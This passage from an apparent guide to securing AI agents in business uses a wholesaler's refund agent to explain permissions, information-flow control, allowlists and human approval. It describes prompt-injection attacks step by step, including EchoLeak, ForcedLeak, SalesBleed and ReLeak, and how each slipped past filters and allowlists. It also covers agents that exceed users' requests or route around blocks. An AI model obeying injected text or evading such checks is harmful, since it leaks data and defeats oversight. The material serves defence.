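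The agent needs a clear message when a request fails. If the message indicates only that something went wrong, the agent may try another route, as agents did in the tool tests. AC4A's dashboard shows which part of the required access is missing, so the user can grant only that part. AC4A also has a mode in which a model identifies and automatically grants the missing permission. Sharma and Grossman call this mode insecure, and it would defeat the purpose of the limit.

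### A wrong refund inside the allowed scope

Suppose the damaged delivery went to Northgate in York, but the first-match search returns Northgate in Leeds. The clerk says "yes, Northgate", and the code limits the task to the Leeds account. The agent issues £450 to Leeds, and the payment passes every check, including the task's own limit. If the agent then tries to pay York, the checks block the payment because York lies outside the task, so the clerk has to start a new task to correct the mistake.

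The agent can also make this error when it has the right customer. All 12 orders are within scope, so it can refund Monday's delivery instead of Friday's, or leave out the tax. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that AC4A can't ensure that the agent takes the correct action, "only that any actions performed are within the allowed permissions".

Narrow permissions limit how much a mistake can cost. If the task allows one refund of up to £500, the wholesaler can lose no more than that before someone notices, but the limit rises to £6,000 if the task allows a refund of that size on each of the 12 orders. Preventing the mistake itself still requires a better lookup or asking the clerk an open question, such as which street the delivery was for, before the code grants access.

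## Controlling where data can flow

To answer Northgate's complaint, the wholesaler's agent has to read Northgate's orders and send an email. With those two permissions, it could also send the orders to a stranger. The finance system checks whether the agent may read an order, and the mail system checks whether it may send a message, but neither checks what the message contains.

Willison (2025) argues that any system can leak data to an attacker if it combines private data, text from the attacker and a way to send information out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent that answers customers' emails has all three, and removing one prevents the theft. The agent that writes the nightly revenue report reads private figures and sends them out, but an attacker can't influence it unless customers can type into a field it reads, such as a payment reference.

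Agents have exposed passwords and customer screenshots by accident. But an attacker can choose what to steal and where to send it, so a company should design its limits with an attacker in mind.

### How outside text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request, the company's rules and any retrieved documents as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts have authority. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an old weakness in computers: because programs and data are stored in the same memory, data can sometimes run as a program.

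The injection is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a database field. The employee using the agent has done nothing wrong and may never see the text. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company, only a way to get text into that content.

### EchoLeak, 2025

Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, found the best-documented case in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how it worked:

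1. The attacker sent an employee an email from outside the company. It covered many common office topics, such as staff leave, so that it would match many questions.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about one of those topics. Copilot searched the mailbox, files, internal sites and chats, and retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Following instructions in the email, the model picked out the most sensitive information it had and put it into the web address of an image.
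4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the information in it, towards the attacker's server.

The employee never had to click on anything, which is why researchers call this a zero-click attack. Microsoft had several defences in place, and each failed for a different reason:

- A filter looked for prompt injections in incoming text. The email's instructions seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the filter let it through.
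- Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but recognised only some of the ways to write them.
- The browser could load images only from approved domains. These included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the browser contacted Microsoft and Microsoft contacted the attacker.
- Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer. The email told it not to mention this one.

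The email's sender had no access to the company's data, but Copilot had the employee's access and used it to follow the email's instructions. This makes Copilot a confused deputy. Ravia calls the fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company leads the model to use data from inside it. Narrower permissions would have reduced what Copilot could retrieve, but an assistant can't search an employee's mailbox without access to it.

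Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, and recommends guardrails that Aim developed. Aim had a commercial interest in recommending them, but that doesn't change the fact that Microsoft's own defences failed. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, proposes better filtering and two structural changes: isolating text from different sources and restricting what the model's output can do.

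### ForcedLeak, 2025

Salesforce sells customer databases, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work on them. Many of these companies have a web form where prospective customers can leave their details, which go straight into the database. The security company Noma found that an attacker could use the form to steal data, as The Hacker News (2025) reported:

1. The attacker fills in the form and puts instructions in its description field.
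2. An employee asks the agent to process new enquiries.
3. The agent follows the employee's request and the hidden instructions, and looks up sensitive details of other enquiries.
4. It sends them out in a request for an image from an approved domain.

The approved domain was related to Salesforce, but its registration had expired and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The domain was still on the list, so the check worked as designed, but the list could not show that someone else might now own the domain.

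Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and it received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce took back control of the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output. Salesforce described the list as protection for cases where an injection has already succeeded. That is the right aim, but the list also needed to cover every route by which data could leave.

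### New ways out after each fix

A year later, researchers at Zenity Labs used the same Salesforce form to get data past the new list, in an attack they called SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack used the domain name system, which computers consult to find the numeric address behind a web name. A lookup sends the name to a server that the domain's owner can control, so an attacker who owns the domain can receive data as part of the name, even if no page loads. The researchers asked for company names and deal sizes, but they could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach.

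In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a new flaw that could have allowed data theft after a single click. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, found by the team that had discovered EchoLeak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains how each attack got data out.

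| Attack | Way in | Way out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image address passed on by a Microsoft service | May 2025 |
| ForcedLeak | Web form | Image address at an expired domain | By September 2025 |
| SalesBleed | Web form | Domain name lookup | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Python code that escaped its network limits | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Email | Link in a document that Copilot created | 11 November 2026 |
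| ReLeak, images | Email | Image address fetched by Bing | 15 November 2026 |

Microsoft's injection filter blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks. Two of them used Copilot's file creation and code execution features, which shows that a new feature can also create a new way for data to leak. The people who discovered the attacks concluded that "too little progress has been made".

These cases are demonstrations by researchers, several of whom work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so they can't show how often criminals steal data this way. Cato Networks, which now owns the team behind EchoLeak and ReLeak, knows of no customers affected by ReLeak. The demonstrations show that a company can't rely on its supplier to have closed every route for leaking data, and that a filter for suspicious text shouldn't be the only defence.

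### How well a model keeps a secret

Companies may not be able to rely on the model itself to withhold confidential data. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a Salesforce benchmark of sales and service work in a simulated customer database, tested this by asking agents for information they should withhold. The agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality. Instructions in the prompt made them withhold more, but often made them worse at their ordinary tasks. The leading agents already struggled with those tasks, completing about 58% of them after a single request and 35% when they had to hold a conversation.

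The models in that test are now old, and newer ones may do better. But an agent can also expose data that nobody asked for. Older models often did this when Zhao and colleagues' shop lookup returned two customers with the same name.

Judging confidentiality takes more than a list of secret fields. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a theory called contextual integrity, under which a disclosure is acceptable if it fits the roles of the sender and recipient and the norms of the situation. For example, the wholesaler may give Northgate's address to the delivery driver but not to a rival caterer. To apply that rule, the model has to identify correctly who will read each message, and an attacker will try to give it false information about the reader.

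One benchmark also covers only some of the ways an agent can leak data. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, no benchmark yet tests an agent across databases, documents, tools and memory under a single privacy policy. The wholesaler can still tell its agent what is confidential, since this takes little effort, but it needs a rule in code for data that must never leave the company.

### Information-flow control

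Data can leave before the agent gives its final answer, so checking only that answer isn't enough. Suppose the agent searches the web for "Northgate Catering" together with the amount it owes. The search engine receives the debt even if the final answer never mentions it. Lahjouji and Colaco count database queries, tool inputs, messages to other agents and saved notes among the places where an agent can leak data.

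Information-flow control covers all of these by labelling data according to sensitivity or trust and restricting where labelled data may go. Each value gets a label (R, t). R is the set of people who may read the value, and t is 1 if its source is trusted and 0 if it isn't. The code around the model then works as follows:

1. **Label every input when it arrives.** The label depends on where the input came from, and never on what the text claims about itself.
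2. **Carry the labels forward.** A value made from two others may go only to people allowed to read both, and is trusted only if both are:

   (R₁, t₁) + (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

3. **Check every outbound call.** If D is the set of recipients, the code allows the call only if D ⊆ R. For inputs that an attacker must not control, such as an email address or a bank account, it also requires t = 1.
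4. **Stop the call if a check fails.** The agent can try another way or ask someone with the authority to release the data.

Because a model's output can depend on anything it has read, the safe default is to give everything it writes the combined label of everything in its context. This makes the second step strict, but the code doesn't have to work out why the model wrote a particular sentence. The checks also work when an injection fully controls the model's output, because the model takes no part in them.

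### One customer email, step by step

Northgate emails the wholesaler about three broken cases. An attacker with access to Northgate's mailbox has added an instruction to the email for any AI assistant to send the wholesaler's profit margin to an outside address. A clerk asks the agent to reply to the complaint.

| Value | Who may read it | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | Staff, Northgate | Yes |
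| Northgate's email | Staff, Northgate | No |
| The record of Friday's order | Staff, Northgate | Yes |
| The profit margin on the account | Staff | Yes |
| A reply based on the request, email and order | Staff, Northgate | No |
| A reply written after also reading the margin | Staff | No |

Suppose the model obeys the added paragraph, looks up the margin and calls the email tool with the outside address. The call fails for two separate reasons: the address isn't among the permitted readers, and it came from an untrusted email.

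If the model ignores the paragraph and never reads the margin, its reply can go to Northgate, because Northgate is allowed to read everything the reply is based on and the agent takes the address from the customer record rather than the email. The reply's wording is still untrusted, but the wholesaler can accept that in an ordinary reply.

Suppose the model looks up the margin as a precaution and then writes a harmless reply that doesn't mention it. The code blocks this reply too, because it can't determine whether the margin influenced the wording. Strict labels get in the way of legitimate work whenever an agent reads more than it needs. The wholesaler could avoid this block by keeping the margin out of the task.

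Tracking only copied values would be more convenient but less secure. An attacker could tell the agent to send an acknowledgement only if the margin is above a certain figure. The message contains no secret, but its arrival shows that the margin is above that figure. Ten such questions can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, enough to find a margin between 0% and 99.9% to one decimal place. With strict labels, the agent couldn't send any of those messages to Northgate after reading the margin.

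A refund raises a different problem because the model's decision to pay is untrusted once it has read the untrusted email. A strict rule would send every such refund to a person. The wholesaler can reduce the email's influence by having a separate model, without any tools, extract only the number of broken cases. Ordinary code then compares that number with the one in the driver's note. If they match, the code calculates the refund from the figure in the note; otherwise, a person decides.

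Labels can also stop someone from combining answers to work out restricted data. Suppose a sales representative may see total refunds but not individual ones. He asks for last month's total refunds in Leeds, £9,400, and then for the total without Northgate, £8,860. The difference is Northgate's £540 refund. An access rule that permits every total would allow both answers. If each total inherits the labels of the refunds in it, the code blocks both until someone decides which totals are safe to release. Lahjouji and Colaco found that, of the mechanisms they surveyed, only information-flow control covers both this kind of combination and inferences drawn across sessions. They recommend it to anyone who can adopt only one advanced mechanism.

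The method depends on correct labels. If a clerk pastes a supplier's email into an internal note, and the code trusts every internal note, it will also trust the instructions in the email. Even a correct label doesn't show whether a statement is true. Northgate could claim that twelve cases were broken when only three were, and the code would record the false number under the right label.

### CaMeL and FIDES

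Two systems from 2025 applied these ideas to AI agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, while the other reads emails and documents but has no tools and can only return values to the program. Northgate's email could therefore change the number of broken cases, but couldn't add a step that sends the profit margin elsewhere. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the company's rules before every tool call.

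On AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injections in simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, while an undefended system completed 84%. Many companies would accept that difference for an agent that handles customer data. The completion figures come from older models and may not hold for newer ones, but the guarantee should, because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

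Planning before reading works for a request such as "refund the broken cases in this email", because the steps are known in advance. It doesn't work for "do whatever Northgate asks", because the plan would depend on untrusted text, but a company probably shouldn't let an agent carry out that request unsupervised anyway.

FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent plan as it goes. It labels data for secrecy and trust, and can store a tool's result under a name so that the agent can pass it to another tool without the planning model seeing the contents. If the model reads the result, it takes on the result's label, and the code restricts its later actions accordingly. This helps with the harmless reply in the Northgate example, because a margin the model hasn't read doesn't restrict what the agent may write.

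Both systems require someone to write the rules for each tool and decide who may read each kind of data. The wholesaler could sensibly start with the email and refund tools, using two reader groups (staff and the customer concerned) and two levels of trust.

### Outbound allowlists

A simpler boundary is an allowlist of destinations, which blocks an agent from sending data anywhere else, whatever the reason. For an agent that answers complaints, the list can contain only the address on file for the customer whose complaint it is answering.

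The attacks on Copilot and Salesforce show three ways such a list can fail:

- **An approved destination changes hands.** The ForcedLeak domain had expired. Each entry needs an owner who renews the domain or removes it from the list.
- **An approved service passes data on.** In EchoLeak, the browser contacted only Microsoft. The company has to consider what each approved service will do with a request.
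- **Data leaves by a route the list doesn't cover.** SalesBleed used domain name lookups, and ReLeak used code and created files.

Broad entries make the second problem worse. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains that this agent hides web addresses unless an administrator has added them as trusted, and it uses the Google Docs address as an example. Attackers can have documents there too, so adding the whole site means trusting far more people than the company's own staff. A narrower entry, such as one shared folder, is safer if the software supports it.

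Hiding web addresses covers only the text an agent shows to a user. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that an agent's tool calls need separate defences. The wholesaler should therefore also block outside connections at the network level, including from anywhere the agent can run code, and open only those that its tools require. An allowlist also can't stop the agent from sending the wrong information to an approved address, such as sending the profit margin to Northgate.

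### Separation between customers

An agent can't reveal one customer's data to another if it never has access to both. The wholesaler can start a new session for each customer, with access only to that customer's records and a document search that covers only that customer's files. If Northgate's email then includes a request for other caterers' prices, the agent can't retrieve them. This boundary works even if the model follows every injected instruction, as long as the tools enforce it.

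Separation between sessions usually fails through something they share. A saved search result, a log or a summary can carry data from one session to another, and a tool server that uses one service account may return any customer's records if its own filter is faulty. The agent also has to start with the right customer. If it confuses the two Harbour Cafés, it will tell one about the other's deliveries even though the sessions are separate.

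Some tasks need data from several customers at once, such as finding out whether one driver is behind a series of breakages. The company can allow this in an internal session that reads only records written by its own staff and can't send anything outside. This removes two of Willison's three conditions while leaving the agent with the private data it needs.

### Less data, and masked data

Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. If each of Northgate's 12 orders has 30 fields, an agent with full access can read 360 values. A reply about Friday's breakages needs perhaps five values, such as the product and the number of broken cases. The agent can't leak data it doesn't receive, and that data adds no restrictions to the labels on its reply.

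Zhang and colleagues propose AgentSandbox, a design for controlling where a personal assistant's data can flow. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile but has no contact with the outside. For each task, a data minimiser passes the necessary details to a temporary agent, which deals with outside services and is removed when the task ends. The system checks every message in and out against fixed rules. If a compromised flight search returns an instruction to pay an attacker $500, the attack can reach only what the temporary agent was given, and can't affect later tasks.

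The weak point is deciding what data a task needs. AgentSandbox's minimiser adjusts its policy according to how well earlier tasks went, so it can withhold necessary data or release too much. The fixed rules are meant to catch excessive releases. The researchers report substantially lower privacy risk with little loss of usefulness, but describe the design as conceptual. The wholesaler's refunds are regular enough for a person to list the fields they require, which avoids relying on a model's judgement.

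Masking hides part of a value or replaces it with a placeholder. The agent can write "We will refund the account ending 27" without ever seeing the full number, and code can insert the complete value into the payment. This protects the number from a model that reveals what it reads, but it can fail in several ways:

- Free text escapes a mask that covers only named fields. A clerk may have typed the full account number into a note.
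- The remaining details can identify someone. If only one café in Ferry Lane buys from the wholesaler, hiding its name achieves little.
- The code may insert the real value into a message to an attacker. It has to check the recipient again at that point.

A mask can also leave exactly the wrong detail visible, as the street names were in Zhao and colleagues' masked list.

For published statistics, a company can instead use differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that including or leaving out one record barely changes the result. The sales representative could then no longer get a reliable figure for Northgate by subtraction. The randomness also makes the results less accurate, so the method may suit a regional trend but not an invoice.

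### Memory shared between sessions

An agent that keeps memory between sessions can carry data past all the boundaries around a single session. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that what an agent saves in one session can reach another user in a later one. An injection can persist the same way. If the agent saves a summary of Northgate's email that includes the attacker's instructions, deleting the email won't remove them from the agent's memory.

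Attackers can exploit an AI assistant's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a set of flaws that the security company Varonis disclosed in August 2026. The attack used malicious web addresses and planted false material in Copilot's lasting memory to get around its safeguards. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws.

It is safest to erase an agent's memory at the end of each task. This prevents leaks and stops injected instructions from persisting, but the agent then has to ask again about preferences that customers have already explained. A compromise is to save a few fixed fields, such as a preferred delivery time, and no free text. Each entry keeps the label of its source, belongs to one customer and expires on a set date. If Northgate's email says "please deliver before ten", the agent can save the time for Northgate's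 next order, but it has no field for any other instruction.

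## Placing human approval steps

Even with narrow permissions and controlled data flows, the wholesaler's agent can pay the wrong Northgate or refund the wrong number of cases. An approval step makes the agent wait until a person allows an action. Ordinary code triggers this step, so it works even when the agent wouldn't have asked a question. The wholesaler already requires a manager's approval for refunds above £500, but it has no such rule for emails, cancelled deliveries or changes to customer records. Managers can't check everything, so the company has to choose which actions need approval and give managers enough information to judge each one.

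### Before the action, after it or during a delay

When approval is required in advance, the agent waits for someone to agree before it acts. This suits actions that cannot be undone, but the work stops until the approver responds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent stay paused if nobody responds, and that the approval screen make this clear.

With a delay, the action goes ahead at a set time unless someone cancels it. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume. The wholesaler could send managers the list of refunds at 3 p.m. and pay any they haven't cancelled at 5 p.m. A delay protects the company only if somebody reads the list.

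Review after the action suits changes that are easy to reverse, such as a corrected phone number. It doesn't delay work, and a reviewer who sees a week's changes together may notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single change. But some changes can be reversed only for a limited time. For example, staff can correct a wrong delivery address only until the van leaves.

In a task with several steps, an early check can prevent a lot of repeated work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. The researchers placed checks partway through each task, using a formula that estimates how long people need to confirm a step, find an error, correct it and redo the work. People finished 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the earlier checks. For a refund, the natural point for a check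 is just after the agent has chosen the account, because every later step is useless if the account is wrong.

### Choosing which actions wait

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple order for these decisions. Code first blocks forbidden actions, then lets low-risk ones through, and sends whatever is left to a person. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For company data, it helps to split damage into the amount of money, the number of people affected and the data leaving the company, and to add doubt about the facts. The wholesaler could proceed as follows:

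1. List every tool call that changes data or sends something out.
2. Ban the ones that no reviewer should be able to approve, such as a payment to a bank account taken from an email.
3. Rate the others on the five criteria below, and let the strictest rating decide.
4. Name a reviewer who knows the subject and has the authority to refuse, and a deputy for absences.
5. Put the rule in the harness or the tool, where the model can't skip it.
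6. Review the ratings every few months, using the errors that turned up later.

| Criterion | Run now, review later | Run after a delay | Wait for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Staff can undo it at any time | Staff can cancel it for a few hours | It is final at once |
| Amount | No money moves | Up to £500 | Above £500 |
| People affected | One customer | 2 to 20 | More than 20 |
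| Data leaving the company | None | Only to the customer it concerns | To anyone else |
| Doubt about the facts | Lookups settled every fact | The agent used a default and disclosed it | Records disagree, or several match |

The £540 Northgate refund needs approval because it exceeds £500 and because the driver's note conflicts with the customer's email. If the agent wrongly left out the tax, the refund would be £450 and fall below the limit, but a manager would still have to approve it because of the conflict. The limit also needs to apply to the combined total of several payments, or the agent could pay £900 without approval as two refunds of £450. Doubt is the hardest criterion to apply because an agent often fails to detect when it is uncertain. Code can measure some of this uncertainty by counting matching records or comparing two figures for the same delivery.

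When a company requires approval because it can't decide on a rule, it only postpones the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. One group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them. People who decided on every action approved 40%, and people who saw only the actions a model passed on to them approved 46%.

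The comparison is rough, because the rule-writers never saw actions they had already allowed or banned, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment. Some approvals may also have been sensible, such as letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which all 31 rule-writers who received that request approved. But the "never" rules blocked everything they covered, so the wholesaler should decide in advance wherever it can.

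### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose the manager gets a message that reads "Allow refund of £540?" with two buttons. It doesn't identify which Northgate will get the money or explain why the agent chose three cases. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, concludes that prompts this bare leave users "essentially guessing". A useful screen would contain five things:

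| The manager needs | For the Northgate refund |
|---|---|
| The exact change | Pay £540 to the customer's original account at 5 p.m.; final after that |
| The record | Northgate Catering in Leeds, delivery of Friday 27 November; another Northgate Catering, in York, has also reported breakages |
| The assumption | The driver counted correctly: 3 broken cases out of 12 |
| The evidence | The driver's note, the customer's email calling the whole delivery unusable, and version 3 of the refund policy |
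| The alternatives | Refund all 12 cases (£2,160), ask the customer for photographs, or refuse |

Reviewers refuse more wrong actions when they have more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, which a reviewer can't tell from the request alone.

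Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Screen | Wrong actions approved | Correct actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

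Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference could be due to chance. Reviewers using either of the two screens with the most information approved 7 out of 30 actions that were wrong because of a chain of earlier steps. If data has passed through several files, the screen probably needs to show each copy in turn.

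Listing the agent's assumptions can also make reviewers too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 technology workers to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. One version of the screen listed the agent's assumptions and marked each task requirement as met or unmet. People who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with this screen and 271 without it. Accuracy hardly changed (77% with the screen, 73% without), but people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it when they used the screen (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

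The researchers suspect the cause was the green ticks beside requirements, some of which the agent had wrongly marked as met. The wholesaler's screen should therefore show the driver's note itself instead of a tick beside "damage confirmed".

Code should copy the exact change from the tool call into the approval request, because the agent's summary may leave something out. The approval should cover only that call, as with LeanGuard's confirmations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds a "modify" button, which would let the manager change three cases to four without starting again.

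### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most prompts probably concerned safe commands, so these rates alone don't prove that people stopped reading. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command, and plans interrupt people less often.

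Anthropic also tested human reviewers by replacing one ordinary prompt in a coding exercise with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results while making that classifier the default. The testers also had no data of their own to lose, so people guarding a real finance system may do better. Neither fact explains why testers refused less often later in a session.

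Experienced people miss subtle errors even when they have time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers code from an agent, some of it with a defect that passed the supplied tests. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the others. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. These results give the wholesaler a reason to choose reviewers who know refunds well, and not to treat the reviewers' confidence as evidence that they are right.

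Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after receiving too many. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may come from tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. Many people then switch the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, weak user review contributed to more than a third of the reports of file damage. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these reports, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

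People who turn off approval prompts don't always stop supervising the agent. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting can work for a long coding task, but a refund goes through in seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt.

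### The workload of 500 actions a day

Suppose the wholesaler's agent takes 500 actions a day that change something, and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of the 500 needs 250 minutes. Reviewing only the 40 riskiest for two minutes each takes 80 minutes.

The comparison below uses catch rates from the experiments. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers refused 45% of wrong actions when shown the short description and 76% when shown the fullest screen. The tired reviewer in the comparison catches 14%, the same rate as Anthropic's testers.

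| Scheme | Time per day | Wrong actions reviewed | Catch rate | Wrong actions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500, bare prompt | 250 minutes | 10 | 45% | 5.5 |
| All 500, bare prompt, tired reviewer | 250 minutes | 10 | 14% | 8.6 |
| 40 riskiest, full screen, good selection | 80 minutes | 8 | 76% | 3.9 |
| 40 riskiest, full screen, poor selection | 80 minutes | 4 | 76% | 7.0 |

The selective scheme takes a third of the time and leaves fewer errors, provided that the 40 actions include at least six of the ten wrong ones. It also blocks fewer correct actions. Reviewers with the bare prompt refused 8.3% of correct actions, which would be about 41 of 490 each day. Reviewers with the full screen refused 14.2%, but under the selective scheme they would see only 32 correct actions a day and refuse four or five.

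In principle, a reviewer could study the full screen for all 500 actions and leave only 2.4 errors. That would take over four and a half hours of close reading at the experiment's median speed, and the catch rate of Anthropic's testers had fallen to 5% after 50 prompts. The 76% catch rate behind the 2.4 figure is also probably too high for an office, because half of the actions in the experiment were wrong and reviewers had good reason to be suspicious. At the wholesaler, only 2% are wrong. Good selection raises the share of wrong actions among those the manager sees to 20%, which may help the manager stay alert.

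The wholesaler can test its selection by checking a random sample of the other 460 actions afterwards. A careful auditor who checks 20 a day for 60 days should find about 5 wrong actions if the selection is good and about 16 if it is poor.

### Software that decides when to ask

Fixed thresholds for amounts and recipients miss some risky actions, so several developers have trained models to sort proposed actions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a small model that classifies each action as one to execute, refer to a person or refuse. Earlier systems mostly labelled actions safe or unsafe, which puts a refund with no stated amount in the same category as the theft of a password.

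The researchers built their training data from 14 patterns. Four lead to execution, such as a plain read or a small change to one record, and five lead to refusal, such as sending internal data to an unauthorised recipient. The five that lead to a question correspond closely to the assumptions in the Northgate refund:

- A necessary detail is missing, such as the amount of a payment.
- The requester's authority is unclear.
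- The action is irreversible and has a large effect.
- The target matches more than one record.
- The action relies on a current state that nobody has checked.

A company can adjust how often Safety Sentry sends actions to a person for approval. The model assigns a probability to each of three options: execute, ask a person, or refuse. If refusal is the most likely, Safety Sentry refuses the action. Otherwise, the code calculates q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask)) and runs the action if q reaches a threshold τ, or asks a person if it doesn't. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for execute, 0.3 for ask and 0.1 for refuse give a q of 0.67. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.38 for a support-ticket system, where this action would run, and 0.78 for a password store, where it would go to a person.

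Safety Sentry chose the correct label in 91.0% of 1,436 test cases, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model tested. Safety Sentry requested approval for 5% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 5% of those that needed approval. On an email service absent from its training, it still led by 85.4% to 80.8%, but needless requests rose to 16.5% and missed requests to 7.7%. If 40 of the wholesaler's 500 daily actions needed approval, the email-service rates would let about 3 of them run unapproved and add about 76 needless requests to the manager's list. A company should therefore measure the error rates on its own actions before relying on such a model.

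Safety Sentry leads partly because it was trained on the labelling rules and the other models were not. The test also measures agreement with labels rather than harm prevented. Two language models proposed the labels, and Chen and colleagues settled the disagreements and checked the whole test set. Safety Sentry can also use a user's saved preferences, such as standing permission for small refunds. Its accuracy on cases that depended on these preferences fell from 87% to 81% when they were contradictory or out of date, so standing permissions need an expiry date.

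Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code makes similar decisions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't get an action approved. In one of the cases it is meant to block, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, much as the wholesaler's agent might pick a Northgate. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

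### Last safeguard or someone to blame

Supporters of human approval point out that a person may know things that no system records, such as a phone call in which the controller suspended refunds to Northgate. At PocketOS, an approval request that named the production database would have given Crane a chance to stop the deletion. Anthropic argues that its classifier outperforms typical users, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

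Critics reply that human approval is often a formality. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites the 93% approval rate as evidence that the person is no longer a meaningful control. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability", because people still miss errors. Parkinson and colleagues add that tight permissions can shift the burden to users, who are likely to approve broad access to get their work done. After a loss, the company can identify who approved the action, even if that person had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

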